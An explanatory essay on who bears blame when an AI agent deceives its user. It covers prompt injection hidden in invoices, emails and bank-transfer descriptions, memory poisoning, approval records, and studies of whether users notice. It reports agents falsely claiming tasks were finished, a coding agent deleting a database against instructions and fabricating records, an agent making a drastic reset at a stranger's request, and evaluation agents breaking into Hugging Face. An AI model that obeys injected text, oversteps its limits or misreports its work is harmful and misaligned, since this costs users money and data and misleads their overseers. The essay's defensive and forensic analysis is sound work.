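# Who is responsible when an AI assistant tricks its user: consent, evidence and forensic reconstruction

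## What does it mean for an assistant to trick its user?

An AI agent, or assistant, is a language model connected to tools, so it can send emails, pay bills, delete files and run programs as well as answer questions. Users usually give agents access to their own accounts. An outsider who manipulates the agent can then do harm through those accounts without stealing a password, and the agent can also cause harm with no outsider involved. Either way, ordinary records tend to show a logged-in user taking or approving the action, so the person who lost money or data can look like a willing participant, and sometimes like the culprit.

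Small firms have begun to let agents handle their bills, so the problem is now a practical one. In October 2026, BILL, Visa and Billtrust announced a pilot in which agents start and complete approved invoice payments through suppliers' websites. Bramwell (2026) describes it as the first live pilot of this kind in *BILL Payment Agent Completes Approved Invoice Payments in First Live Supplier-Portal Pilot*. In November, Aion launched a finance agent that pays bills and chases invoices, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Aion Launches AI Agent for Business Finance, Banking, Payments, Cards & Credit* (2026). PYMNTS's *AI Agents Start Paying Invoices Inside Supplier Portals* (2026) cites a survey of 2,474 small and mid-size businesses, in which 31% wanted AI from their financial institution to keep track of bills or invoices but only 21% wanted it to pay them.

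### A loop with somebody's login

The programmer Simon Willison defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". In an agent that settles invoices, for example, a program around the model gives it the user's instruction and a list of tools, such as one for reading email and one for making payments. The model writes a request to read the inbox. The program carries out the request and adds the text of the emails to the model's context, which is everything the model reads when it chooses its next action. The model then runs again on this longer text and writes another request, perhaps for a payment, and the loop continues until it produces a final answer for the user. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) describe the same cycle in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US standards institute NIST. Many agents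 also keep a memory. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) examined the open-source assistant OpenClaw and describe a loop that updates a lasting store as well as the current context, so text that arrived with one task can still affect a later one.

The program around the model, rather than the model itself, connects to the bank, and it needs a credential that the bank will accept, usually the user's own. The agent may work in a browser where she has already logged in, or she may click through a consent screen, after which the service issues a token (a kind of digital pass) that lets the agent in on her behalf. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) attributes this practice to how companies manage identities, in directories designed for people who join, change jobs and leave. An agent does none of these things,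 so administrators lend it a service account or a person's login. After that, nobody reading the log can tell from the name alone whether the agent or the person acted.

South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, calls this impersonation and wants delegation to replace it. Under delegation, the agent proves that it is acting for a user and within what limits, but remains identifiable as separate from that user. The technology for simple cases exists, but in February 2026 the NIST draft still listed as an open question how to tie an agent's actions back to a human authorisation.

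South also distinguishes between precise and open-ended instructions. Someone who fills in a payment form states exactly what she wants, but if she forwards an email thread and asks the agent to deal with it, the agent has to work out what she wants and how far her permission goes, partly from text that other people wrote.

### Text that the agent takes for an order

Prompt injection is text placed in material the agent reads, such as an email or an invoice, which the agent follows as if it were an instruction from its user. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives the example of a recruiter's system that tells a model to score CVs. A candidate adds a hidden line to their CV telling the model to approve the application, and the model may comply even though the candidate hasn't broken into any system.

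Engineers solved a similar problem in databases, SQL injection, by making the database treat whatever a visitor types as data and never as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, doubts that language models will ever get such a fix, because a model predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, with no separate channel for commands. David C therefore calls it an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that a stranger can get it to use privileges that the stranger lacks. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly concludes that the labels and dividers developers put around untrusted documents help but give no hard guarantee.

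Developers have nonetheless made injection harder. Early models learned to follow instructions but not which ones to ignore, as *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) recounts. Newer ones learn to rank the developer's instructions above the user's, and the user's above anything a tool returns. The ranking helps only if the model recognises where text came from. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models judge this more by how the text sounds than by its label. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the model was least confused about the source to 70% where it was most confused. In another of their tests, plain hidden commands failed at least 98% of the time against every model but one. A fraudster who sends one invoice containing a plain hidden command will therefore probably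 get nothing, but sending a thousand costs little more.

Fraudsters are trying to trick AI agents with hidden instructions. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a campaign that the email-security firm Sublime Security observed in October 2026. The emails contained fake invoices for about $88,000, typically addressed to financial controllers, with the usual pressure on the human reader and a hidden instruction for any agent that handled the mail. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security firm Barracuda also found phishing emails aimed at both people and agents. Mascellino's July article, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, describes hidden text, found on websites by another firm, Zscaler, that was meant to push agents into cryptocurrency payments. All three firms sell protection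 against such attacks, and a message of this kind shows that someone tried to trick an agent, but not that any agent paid.

### Where the deception starts

An assistant tricks its user when its output gives her a false belief and she acts, or fails to act, because of it. The assistant need not intend this. The cause can be an outside attacker, a fault, or a goal that the model pursues by itself.

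Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, use the term agent-mediated deception for cases where an attacker corrupts what an agent reads, what it remembers or the tools it uses, and the compromised agent then misleads its user. They argue that this differs from ordinary phishing because the user started the task herself. While she waits for her agent, she mostly wonders whether the job is done, rather than whether something is unsafe, as she would with an unexpected email.

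An attacker may need little access to trick a user through an assistant. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) report a test on a real bank in which their security company, Blue41, sent a €0.02 transfer with instructions in the description field. When the customer later asked the bank's assistant about recent transactions, it fetched that description too and could then deliver a convincing phishing message, even though the attacker had never contacted the customer directly.

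An outsider can also deceive an assistant with ordinary lies, without injecting a command. After the shoe brand Russell & Bromley closed its website, fraudsters set up copies, and ChatGPT included some of them in its shopping answers. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a December 2026 commentary from the London security think tank RUSI, uses the case to argue that fraudsters now need only fool the tools people rely on.

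Faults can occur without a fraudster. The plainest is a fabricated report, in which the agent writes that it has confirmed bank details with a supplier but the log of its tool calls contains no such check. *Whose Credential Is It?* (2026) uses a simulated set of apps with 99 users to examine a different fault, in which an agent serving one person uses another person's login stored in its memory. The overall rate of harm is the product of three rates: how often somebody else's login reaches the agent's prompt, how often the agent then uses it, and how often that use changes something in the account. The agent usually knows whom it is serving when it saves a login, so the designer can choose to have it record the owner's name too. A victim of this fault would find that her own valid credentials had been used for an act that neither she nor any attacker wanted.

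The evidence for the third origin is less direct. In July 2026, agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) recounts that Hugging Face contained the attack and began reconstructing it, while OpenAI separately noticed odd activity inside its own evaluation. The attack was autonomous but did not work by deceiving an assistant's user, so it is evidence only that agents can do harm without an intruder directing them. In an office, a model with its own goal of emptying the invoice queue might describe doubtful invoices to the owner as routine.

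Investigators may struggle to tell these origins apart. Gruber and Hilgert cite laboratory experiments by Shapira and colleagues in which OpenClaw agents followed instructions from people who were not their owners. An investigator could fairly call this either an attack by the stranger or a fault in the agent. Gruber and Hilgert also cite Schneider and Breitinger on how hard it is to determine whether a system simply executed its predefined logic or behaved more independently. A trick can also have more than one origin. For example, hidden text may supply false bank details, and the agent's careless summary may then omit the one phrase that would have made the user suspicious.

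### Three questions inside "who did it?"

Suppose a clerk believes a forged letter and pays the forger with the manager's company card. The card statement shows the manager's name because the account is the manager's, but the clerk made the payment under the forger's influence.

Attributing an agent's act, like attributing the clerk's, means establishing whose account the act went through, who or what performed it, and what influenced that actor. Gruber and Hilgert similarly describe the forensic difficulty as the gap between what the agent did and what the user requested, knew or intended. For systems in which several agents share a job, *SARC* (2026), a proposal for governing agents, would have logs record separately who requested an action, which agent planned it, which agent executed it and under whose authority, on the principle that "an agent acting on behalf of a user is not the user".

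Legal responsibility is a separate question. A company can be liable for what a machine did while no employee was watching, and a person who pressed the button can be excused if somebody deceived her into doing it. The legal tests also vary: "authorised" has one meaning in payment law, which decides whether the bank must refund the money, and other meanings in contract and criminal law. Lawyers could therefore still disagree about who pays, even with a complete and correct reconstruction of the event.

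### An invented fraud in three variants

This hypothetical case adapts one that RUSI uses to test the UK's payment rules. A two-person firm lets an agent handle its invoices under £1,000. A fraudster emails an invoice for £940 that appears to come from a regular supplier. The name and the sum are what the firm expects. Text that a human reader would not see contains an instruction to use different bank details, which belong to the fraudster. The agent follows the instruction.

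In variant A, the firm has given the agent a standing permission, which authorizes a whole class of payments in advance without approval of each one. When the agent pays, the fraudster has, strictly speaking, deceived only the agent. The owner is deceived too as soon as the agent reports that it has paid the supplier, and discovers the fraud when the real supplier asks for its money.

In variant B, the firm requires the owner to approve each payment. The agent prepares the transfer and asks her to approve "the usual supplier payment". She does, and the system stores an approval record. This is the log entry showing that she accepted what the agent proposed.

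In variant C, the agent can read the mail and give advice but cannot make payments. It tells the owner that the supplier has changed banks and passes on the new account details. She logs in to the bank and makes the payment herself.

The final act is the last step that causes the harm, here the payment order or the click that releases the payment. The agent performs it in some variants and the owner in others, while the account stays the same.

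| Variant | Account | Final act | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The firm's | The agent sends the payment | Hidden text, on the agent |
| B | The firm's | The owner approves the payment | Hidden text, on the agent; the agent's description, on the owner |
| C | The firm's | The owner sends the payment | Hidden text, on the agent; the agent's advice, on the owner |

In every variant, someone at the bank who opens only the payment record sees £940 leave the firm's account for new bank details, in a session with valid credentials. In variant A the agent sent the money, but if it used the owner's login, she appears to have sent it herself. In variant B she pressed the button believing that she was approving a payment to her supplier. If the approval ran through the bank's own app, the record may also hold her confirmation, which suggests that she checked the payment and agreed to it. If she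 approved it inside the assistant, the bank may see no approval at all, and B looks just like A. In variant C she made the payment by hand, but the record wrongly suggests that she also decided on it alone. The bank has no sign that an agent was involved, and a suspicious reader could take her for a careless customer, or for someone who knew exactly where the money was going.

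## Why can a tricked user's act look voluntary in the records?

OWASP (2025), a non-profit that catalogues software security risks, lists what happens to the owner in variants B and C as ASI09, "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation", in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which more than 100 specialists helped to write. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the post by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario that launched the list in December, explains that people approved harmful actions because an agent's explanation was confident and polished. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, gives an example close to variant B. An office assistant tells a finance operator that a supplier payment is safe because the assistant has verified the policy requirements. A false entry in the assistant's memory has corrupted that check, and the operator approves a fraudulent payment.

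Two security firms' summaries of ASI09 differ on how thoroughly the agent's role is hidden from investigators. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI09* says the agent manipulates a person into "performing the final, audited action, making the agent's role invisible to forensics". SecureFlag's *Human-Agent Trust Exploitation Vulnerability in LLM* says only that the agent's role can be "hard to detect later, because logs show the user approved it". An honest victim has nothing to point to if the agent's role is invisible, but if it is only hard to detect, she may be able to prove her account, provided somebody kept the right evidence and knows where to look.

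In Variant A, nobody misleads the owner into making the payment, so it fits better under another entry, ASI01, which covers attackers who redirect an agent's goals. Her bank's records can still look much the same.

### What each system would record

Suppose that in variants A and B, the agent works in the owner's browser, on a laptop where she logged in to her email and bank that morning. In variant C, it reads her email the same way, but she goes to the bank herself. The identity system in the table is whatever service checks logins and issues tokens.

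| Where the record is | A: the agent pays | B: the owner approves | C: the owner pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | £940 to new bank details, from the owner's session on her usual laptop | The same payment, perhaps with a confirmation from her phone | The same sum, with the new details entered by hand |
| Email server | An invoice arrived, and someone opened it from the owner's account | As in A | As in A |
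| Identity system | The owner's login that morning | The same login, plus a second check if the bank asked for one | A fresh login by the owner just before the payment |
| Laptop | Visits to the inbox and the bank's payment page | The same visits, and a click on an approval button | Visits to the inbox, then the assistant, then the bank |
| What a reader would infer | The owner read the invoice and paid it | The owner checked the payment and agreed to it | The owner chose to pay a new account, carelessly or knowingly |

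Every entry is accurate. The reader goes wrong by assuming that the person who logged in also made the decision.

Of these four places, only the email server is sure to hold the fraudster's text, and an investigator may miss it there at first. An investigator who opens the invoice normally sees the same plausible bill the owner would have seen. If the visible part carries the supplier's genuine bank details, the owner looks worse, because she seems to have received a correct invoice and sent the money somewhere else. The discrepancy begins to count in her favour only when the investigator extracts the hidden text.

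The records would hold more evidence if the firm had connected the agent through a consent screen. The identity system would then have a token in the name of the assistant's app. The token would show that an agent could have made the payment, though it would not prove that the agent did.

### The user's name on the agent's act

In a separate guide to scoring the risks of agents, OWASP attributes much of the difficulty to agents temporarily taking on the roles and permissions of whoever set them to work. A single job can then run under several identities and leave fragments in the logs of several companies, with no shared reference number to connect them. OWASP calls the result a "forensic black hole". That seems too strong for the invoice fraud, which involves one email and one payment, perhaps a few minutes apart, so an investigator could match the times by hand. The phrase better fits a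 large company whose agents pass thousands of jobs a day to one another.

A user can look responsible in the log without having done anything unusual. In June 2025, researchers demonstrated that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, send out confidential data. The victim did not have to click on anything in the email, and Copilot used the victim's own permissions, as Sotiropoulos notes. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) add in *The Agent Incident Registry* that the leak took place while the user was using Copilot for something else. An activity log would therefore show her using Copilot, with access to the data, when the data was sent out. Kumar and colleagues record the case as a demonstration because they found no documented harm to a customer.

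Giving the agent its own name in the records solves only part of the problem. ASD's ACSC, the Australian government's cyber security centre, and its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom describe a hypothetical agent that handles a company's purchasing. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent relies on and uses it to gain the agent's power to change contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look legitimate, which delays detection. They correctly list the agent as having approved the payments, which is its job, but they contain no sign of the outside influence.

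Even researchers trying to record who acted cannot always tell. Kumar and colleagues collected 487 agent-related events that became public between 2022 and 2026, and sorted them partly by whether the agent acted or a person acted on its output. They marked the causal role as debatable in 113 records, nearly a quarter of the total. One curator assigned or settled the labels and a second person reviewed them with the labels visible, so the figure reflects shared doubts rather than measured disagreement between independent judges. A bank's fraud team with one line in a payment log has much less evidence than these researchers, who had a public source to quote for each event.

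### A click without its screen

An approval record often contains only a user's name, a time and a reference to the action. In variant B the owner read the words "the usual supplier payment" and pressed a button. If the system stores only her click, a later reader has to guess what she agreed to.

A more detailed record can hurt the user's case more. Suppose the system copies the details of the payment order, including the new account number, into the approval record. Anyone who reads the entry later will naturally assume that the number was on her screen, when she saw only the agent's description. To judge what she approved, an investigator needs the text and figures that the system displayed to her, not just the payment order.

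The click is also weak evidence of attention. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026), a survey of attacks on that assistant, describes consent fatigue, in which users come to approve requests mechanically instead of judging each one. An owner who approves forty supplier payments a month leaves forty similar entries, which don't show which payments she examined and which she approved without checking. Li and colleagues argue that users are also less wary during tasks they started themselves.

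The same survey covers agents that delete files, send bulk messages or change settings without asking for confirmation. An investigator then finds no approval record and may treat the user's original request as her approval, although "sort out my inbox" is not agreement to a particular deletion. PointGuard AI lists a further pattern, "consent laundering", in which a user opens what she thinks is a harmless preview and this triggers an action, so the log would correctly show that she opened it.

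An approval can also come from the wrong person. In February 2026, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues tested this kind of confusion in *Agents of Chaos* with six OpenClaw agents. Each agent had an owner, an email account, lasting memory and access to Discord, a chat service. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks talking to the agents and trying to make them misbehave. In one case, a researcher named Natalie, who did not own the agent, gave it a fictional password to keep secret, then asked it to delete the email containing the password. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, and when she pressed it, it proposed resetting the whole email account. She agreed, and agreed again when the agent asked a second time. It then carried out what it called the "nuclear" option and lost access to its mail.

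The agent carried out a drastic step only after two confirmations, but neither came from its owner, Chris. The email account had been set up for the agent to use on his behalf. The procedure looks careful on paper, and if a log stored the confirmations without any check on who gave them, a reader could easily conclude that Chris had.

The experiment shows that such failures can happen but gives little evidence of how often. Shapira and colleagues gave the agents unrestricted control of their machines and let strangers talk to them, against OpenClaw's security advice. The researchers were looking for weaknesses and did not try to estimate failure rates.

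### When the agent's own report is wrong

After the reset, Chris's agent said the job was done, but it had not reliably checked that the secret was gone. Shapira and colleagues repeatedly saw agents report that they had finished a task when the state of the system did not match the report. In some cases, an agent said it had deleted confidential information that was still accessible.

Similar things happen outside the laboratory. In July 2025 a coding agent on Replit, a platform for building software, reportedly deleted a company's live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. According to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*, it also fabricated thousands of records and wrongly said that the deletion was irreversible. No attacker was involved. Anyone who relied on the agent's account would have misunderstood what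 had happened and whether they could repair the damage.

A false report affects the user as well as the investigator. In variant A, it leaves the owner with no reason to complain until the real supplier chases the debt, perhaps a month later. By then, her silence since the payment looks like satisfaction to the bank, and some of the logs that would have helped her may have expired.

An agent with enough access can also remove evidence. ASD's ACSC and its partners give the example of an employee who asks an agent to install a security update and clear the firewall's logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it, even though the employee has no authority over the logs. OWASP's scoring guide includes a scenario closer to the invoice fraud, in which hidden text in an email makes an agent send confidential information to the attacker and then delete the email. If that happened to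 the two-person firm, the inbox would no longer contain the fraudster's instruction. The guide also warns that attackers may add false log entries, which would be harder to spot than missing ones. These scenarios are all hypothetical, and the documented cases of wrong reports, such as Replit's, happened without an attacker.

### Advice leaves its trace somewhere else

In variant C the agent has no access to the bank. The conversation that persuaded the owner is in the assistant's history, the payment is in the bank's records, and the owner is the only link between the two.

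Nagar, Waugh and Ragazzi of Kroll, a firm that investigates cyber attacks, examined a real case with the same structure. A Mac had been infected with AMOS, a program that steals data. Attackers had prepared a ChatGPT conversation that claimed to fix a problem with the Mac's sound, and used Google Ads to place it at the top of search results. The link led to the genuine ChatGPT site. The victim copied a command from the conversation and ran it, which installed the malware.

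Nagar and colleagues classify the infection under "User Execution", a category for attacks in which the victim runs the harmful program. The category comes from MITRE ATT&CK, the security industry's standard catalogue of attack techniques. The label is correct, but a hurried reader might take it to mean that the user was simply careless, because the computer's command log would show only that a person typed an instruction and the computer carried it out. The browsing history listed the visit to the ChatGPT conversation, which the command log would not show.

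The Kroll case is limited as evidence about agents. The victim read a ChatGPT conversation that somebody else had arranged. ChatGPT did nothing on the victim's computer, and nobody had compromised an assistant that the victim was already using. When Kroll tried to recreate the conversation, ChatGPT responded with a safety message, so it is unclear how the attackers got the harmful text. Kroll calls the investigation recent but does not say when the infection happened or how many people fell for the trick.

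The copies of Russell & Bromley's website reached shoppers in a similar way. According to RUSI, the scam-checking service Ask Silver reported in June 2026 that ChatGPT was recommending them. A shopper who followed one of those links would enter her own card number on the fraudster's page. Her bank would record an online purchase that she made herself, but not that ChatGPT had recommended the shop. Ask Silver's finding concerns ChatGPT's answers and does not establish how many people paid.

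Such cases are probably undercounted. RUSI cites the 2025–26 assessment by Report Fraud, the UK's national reporting agency, which recorded a 370% rise in fraud reports that identify AI as an enabler. A case like variant C can be counted there only if someone realises that an assistant played a part and mentions it.

Kumar and colleagues' registry has a similar gap. It contains 380 records in which the agent acted and only 36 in which a person acted on an AI system's output. Real harm occurred in 124 of the 380 and 31 of the 36. This difference does not show that advice is more dangerous than action, and Kumar and colleagues warn against reading their figures as failure rates. More than half of the registry consists of weaknesses that researchers reported or demonstrated, usually before anyone was harmed. Bad advice, however, tends to become public only after someone has followed it, lost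 something and connected the loss with the conversation.

### How invisible is the agent's part?

PointGuard AI's word "invisible" is accurate for the bank's payment record in all three variants, but not for the incidents that investigators have explained, because some other record survived in each of them. Kroll had the browsing history. Shapira and colleagues had the Discord conversations and the agents' session logs, so they could see that Natalie, not Chris, had asked for the reset.

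For the invoice fraud, the best such record would be the agent's transcript, the stored sequence of messages, tool calls and tool results. In variant A, it should contain the invoice's hidden text, followed by a payment call with the fraudster's account number. In variant B, it should also contain the phrase "the usual supplier payment", which the owner read before she approved. In variant C, the crucial line is the agent's statement that the supplier had changed banks. An investigator could read any of these in a few minutes and would form a very different view of the owner than from the payment log alone. SecureFlag's "hard to detect" is therefore the better description, at least where a transcript exists.

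Somebody has to ask for the transcript. The bank has no reason to do so in variant C, since none of its records mention an assistant. The owner may not offer it if she still believes that the agent passed on honest information and that the supplier is at fault. The transcript may also be stored by the assistant's provider, which might delete it after a set period, or in an account whose history the owner clears from time to time. Some agents keep files on the user's machine that can help, but the agents can sometimes change them. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* could rewrite their own memory and operating instructions.

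It is hard to say how often the agent's part goes unnoticed, because people who collect cases can find only those with a surviving trace. Kumar and colleagues set aside 52 leads for which they could not retrieve a supporting source. Cases in which nobody suspected an agent would not have become leads at all.

Even a complete transcript can show only that misleading text reached the owner before she paid, not that she believed it. An owner who was working with the fraudster could have received the same invoice and advice and made the same payment.

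## How likely is a user to notice the deception?

Anyone deciding whether to blame the owner for the lost £940 will probably ask what a careful person in her place would have noticed. In experiments, most people working with a compromised assistant notice nothing wrong. Careful people are only a little more likely to notice, and what the screen shows them makes a larger difference.

People tend to trust automated systems too much and check their output too little, which psychologists call automation bias. The problem is older than language models. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) cites Bainbridge's "ironies of automation", the observation that automating routine work turns people into supervisors while depriving them of the practice they need to step in when the system fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) makes the same argument about agents.

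### The HAT-Lab experiment

The most direct evidence comes from HAT-Lab, a simulated workplace that Li and colleagues built to study agent-mediated deception. Their 303 paid participants, nearly nine in ten of whom had a degree, each used agents for three of nine everyday or professional tasks. Every task contained an attack that the participants did not know about.

Five attacks changed what the agent perceived by hiding text in documents or web pages, which distorted a cover letter, a ranking of job candidates, a medical report, a code review and a web search. Three others used the agent's memory to make it recommend malicious software, copy a user's health details into a flight booking, or email private data to the attacker and delete the evidence. The remaining attack corrupted a tool that a travel assistant used to act, and made it overstate a rival taxi firm's fare.

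Li and colleagues then asked participants whether they had noticed anything "unusual or questionable" in the agent's output. Among those who had seen only a general disclaimer at the start, 8.6% answered "yes" or "unsure". This rate is generous because it includes vague doubts, and only 2.7% also described the attack correctly. A user with a vague doubt might delay a payment, but she could not tell her bank what had happened.

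Across all the warnings that Li and colleagues tested, the perception rate was 14.1%. Their percentages seem to be shares of tasks rather than of people, since 85 of the 303 participants (about 28%) noticed something at least once.

Before the tasks, 75.3% of participants felt confident that they could spot problems with AI. The more confident participants noticed 8.0% of the attacks, about the same as the less confident, who noticed 8.9%. Participants who said they had relied on their own judgment did somewhat better, noticing 12.9% with the general disclaimer.

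Results for four of the tasks show how much depended on the kind of attack:

| Task | What the compromised agent did | Noticed, general disclaimer | Noticed, interrupting alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Stopped searching and invented its citations | 9.8% | 50% |
| Cover letter | Inserted an odd spelling | 6.3% | 40% |
| Email | Sent private data to the attacker and deleted the evidence | 9.3% | 15% |
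| Travel | Overstated a rival's fare | 7.9% | 15% |

The alert helped most where people could check the output at a glance. A changed bank account is more like the travel and email tasks, because the owner would have to look up an old invoice or call the supplier to check it.

In the medical task, participants noticed only 7.3% of the attacks, although they rated it the most serious of the nine. Li and colleagues conclude that people recognise a risky task and still fail to act on that knowledge. This seems too strong, because their sample questionnaire describes the attack before asking how serious it is, so a high rating may reflect what people had just learned.

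### Experts and the six failure modes

With the general disclaimer, people with advanced IT or coding skills noticed 6.8% of the attacks, and everyone else noticed 9.6%. In the task where the agent recommended malicious software, the skilled group noticed none and the others 8.1%. Li and colleagues call this the "Expert's Paradox" and suggest that experts judge the quality of the work but trust the agent's process. The overall gap is under three percentage points, so the evidence that expertise did not help people notice attacks is stronger than the evidence that it made them less likely to.

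Expertise can help when the fault lies in the work itself. Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 programmers a coding agent that sometimes wrote code with a defect the automatic checks did not catch. Beginners found and fixed 17% of these defects, and advanced programmers 57%. A bookkeeper might spot a wrong VAT calculation sooner than most people, but would be no better at seeing hidden text in an invoice.

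Li and colleagues sort the reasons people missed attacks into six patterns. Some people focused so much on the task that they had no attention left for security (task-focused tunnelling). Some checked the first few results and trusted the rest (partial verification), and some accepted a risk because the agent was useful (utility override). Others took warnings as a sign that the product was safe (transparency preference), assumed that an agent which worked well must be secure (algorithmic adherence), or grew less careful after good experiences (vigilance degradation). An owner whose agent has handled forty invoices correctly could fit several of these patterns. Utility override is the most awkward for her because it means she saw a risk and went ahead.

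### Which warnings worked

Li and colleagues randomly assigned each participant one kind of warning. The general disclaimer appeared once, and only 24% of those shown it noticed it. A small reminder beside every answer raised the perception rate to 20.0%. An alert that stopped the work and required an acknowledgement when the agent's output looked suspicious raised it to 25.0%. Correct identification also rose, apparently from 2.7% to 17.2%, though the paper labels those figures inconsistently. It also gives two conflicting sets of group sizes, so the exact differences between warnings are uncertain.

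Even with the alert, people noticed nothing in three quarters of cases. The alert depends on some part of the system recognising the output as suspicious, which may not happen in a real attack. People who missed the attack also often trusted the agent more after seeing reminders or alerts, and one said the alert had improved their "overall sense of safety".

### When the assistant only gives advice

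In variant C the agent can only advise, and earlier evidence suggests that advice can be enough. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, randomly assigned 233 people to financial or emotional decisions and to one of three assistants. One assistant was neutral, one had a hidden goal of steering the person towards a harmful option, and one had the same goal plus a list of psychological tactics. Each scenario, such as buying a fitness tracker or handling criticism at work, offered one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, talked to the assistant for at least ten turns and rated them again.

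In the financial scenarios, people moved to a harmful option in 61.4% of cases with the manipulative assistant, 59.6% with the version with tactics, and 28.3% with the neutral one. In the emotional scenarios, the rates were 42.3%, 41.5% and 12.8%. (The abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8% for the main financial comparison, but the effect size in the results matches 61.4% and 28.3%.) The differences from the neutral assistant were 0.64 to 0.68 on Cohen's h, which measures the gap between two proportions. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

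Most participants still found the manipulative assistants helpful. In the financial scenarios, 13.2% of those with the simpler manipulative assistant mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, as did 28.9% of those whose assistant had tactics. The tactics made the manipulation easier to notice but no more effective. The purchases were hypothetical, and the assistants knew each participant's personality traits and had ten turns to persuade them, whereas the agent in variant C needs to make only one false statement about a supplier's bank.

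### How people review approval requests

People notice more deception when they have to approve a specific action. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In one example, a user wants an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some supplier invoices. Hidden instructions make the agent attach the full invoice rows, and the agent then asks permission to send an ordinary-looking file to the right person.

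Participants approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests with a conventional prompt, which gave a short description of the action. They approved 43.3% when the prompt included the exact details, and 32.5% when it added the user's original instruction and a full log. Approval was 24.2% with a display that also explained the combined consequence, but the study was too small to establish that this display worked better than the one with the log. Participants still approved 85.8% of the safe requests with the fullest display, compared with 91.7% with the conventional prompt, so they weren't simply refusing everything.

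A clearer display does not always help users spot errors more accurately. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface helped people find an agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but it did not make them meaningfully more accurate.

In ordinary use, unsafe requests are rare and people get used to approving them all. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts, and most of those prompts are probably safe. According to the developer site Hyrax, testers in an Anthropic experiment caught only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The share they caught fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was arguing for replacing these prompts with an automatic check, so it had a reason to publicise the figures.

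Setting an assistant to ask first does not guarantee that the user will review its requests carefully, either. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant that tried to take seven actions nobody had requested. People who had to approve every action allowed 40.3% of the seven. Others wrote their own rules in advance, mostly choosing "ask", and approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions the assistant asked about. There was no attacker and the descriptions of the actions were accurate, so some people may have approved actions because they liked them. Almost everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight.

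The time a person spends on a review may be a better sign of whether she noticed a problem than her confidence is. The programmers in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues missed 43 of 71 hidden defects, and in 34 of those 43 cases they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. A quick approval in variant B would therefore suggest that the owner did not look closely, but a willing accomplice would also approve quickly.

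### What a failure to object proves

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an investigator has 1,000 cases like variant B. A fraudster deceived the owner in 900 of them, and the owner was helping the fraudster in the other 100. Assume that an owner who was helping never objects, because she wants the payment to go through.

If deceived owners notice something 8.6% of the time, and all who notice object, then 77 of the 900 object and 823 stay silent. The 100 willing owners also stay silent, so 10.8% of the 923 silent owners are willing, compared with 10% of all 1,000 owners. Silence therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 ÷ 0.914, or about 1.09, where 1 would mean that it carried no information.

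The result depends on the quality of the warning. The table shows the same calculation with other rates from the experiments. It counts users as silent if they failed to notice the deception or approved an unsafe request.

| What the owner saw | Deceived owners who stay silent | Willing owners among the silent |
|---|---|---|
| General disclaimer (Li and colleagues) | 91.4% | 11% |
| Interrupting alert (Li and colleagues) | 75.0% | 13% |
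| Conventional approval prompt (Hossain and colleagues) | 55.0% | 17% |
| Fullest approval display (Hossain and colleagues) | 24.2% | 31% |

Approval after a full and accurate display is meaningful evidence against the owner, but more than two thirds of the silent owners in this example are still victims. The results also depend on what is assumed about willing owners. An accomplice who expects an investigation might raise a false objection to protect herself. If one in ten accomplices did so, silence after a general disclaimer would be very slight evidence of innocence.

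The experiments are an imperfect guide to how often users would notice a real fraud. Participants worked on simulated tasks in scenarios chosen by the researchers, with none of their own money at stake. An owner might look harder at a payment from her own account. But nobody would ask her afterwards whether she had seen anything odd, and she would not expect half of her approval requests to be unsafe. Some people who notice a problem also say nothing, which would make silence even less informative.

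### When ignoring a warning is a fault

The calculation is about whether the owner was complicit, but a bank may accuse the owner only of carelessness. Carelessness depends on what a careful person should have done, which may differ from what most people do. By that standard, a user who ignores a clear, specific warning bears some of the fault, even if many others would have ignored it too.

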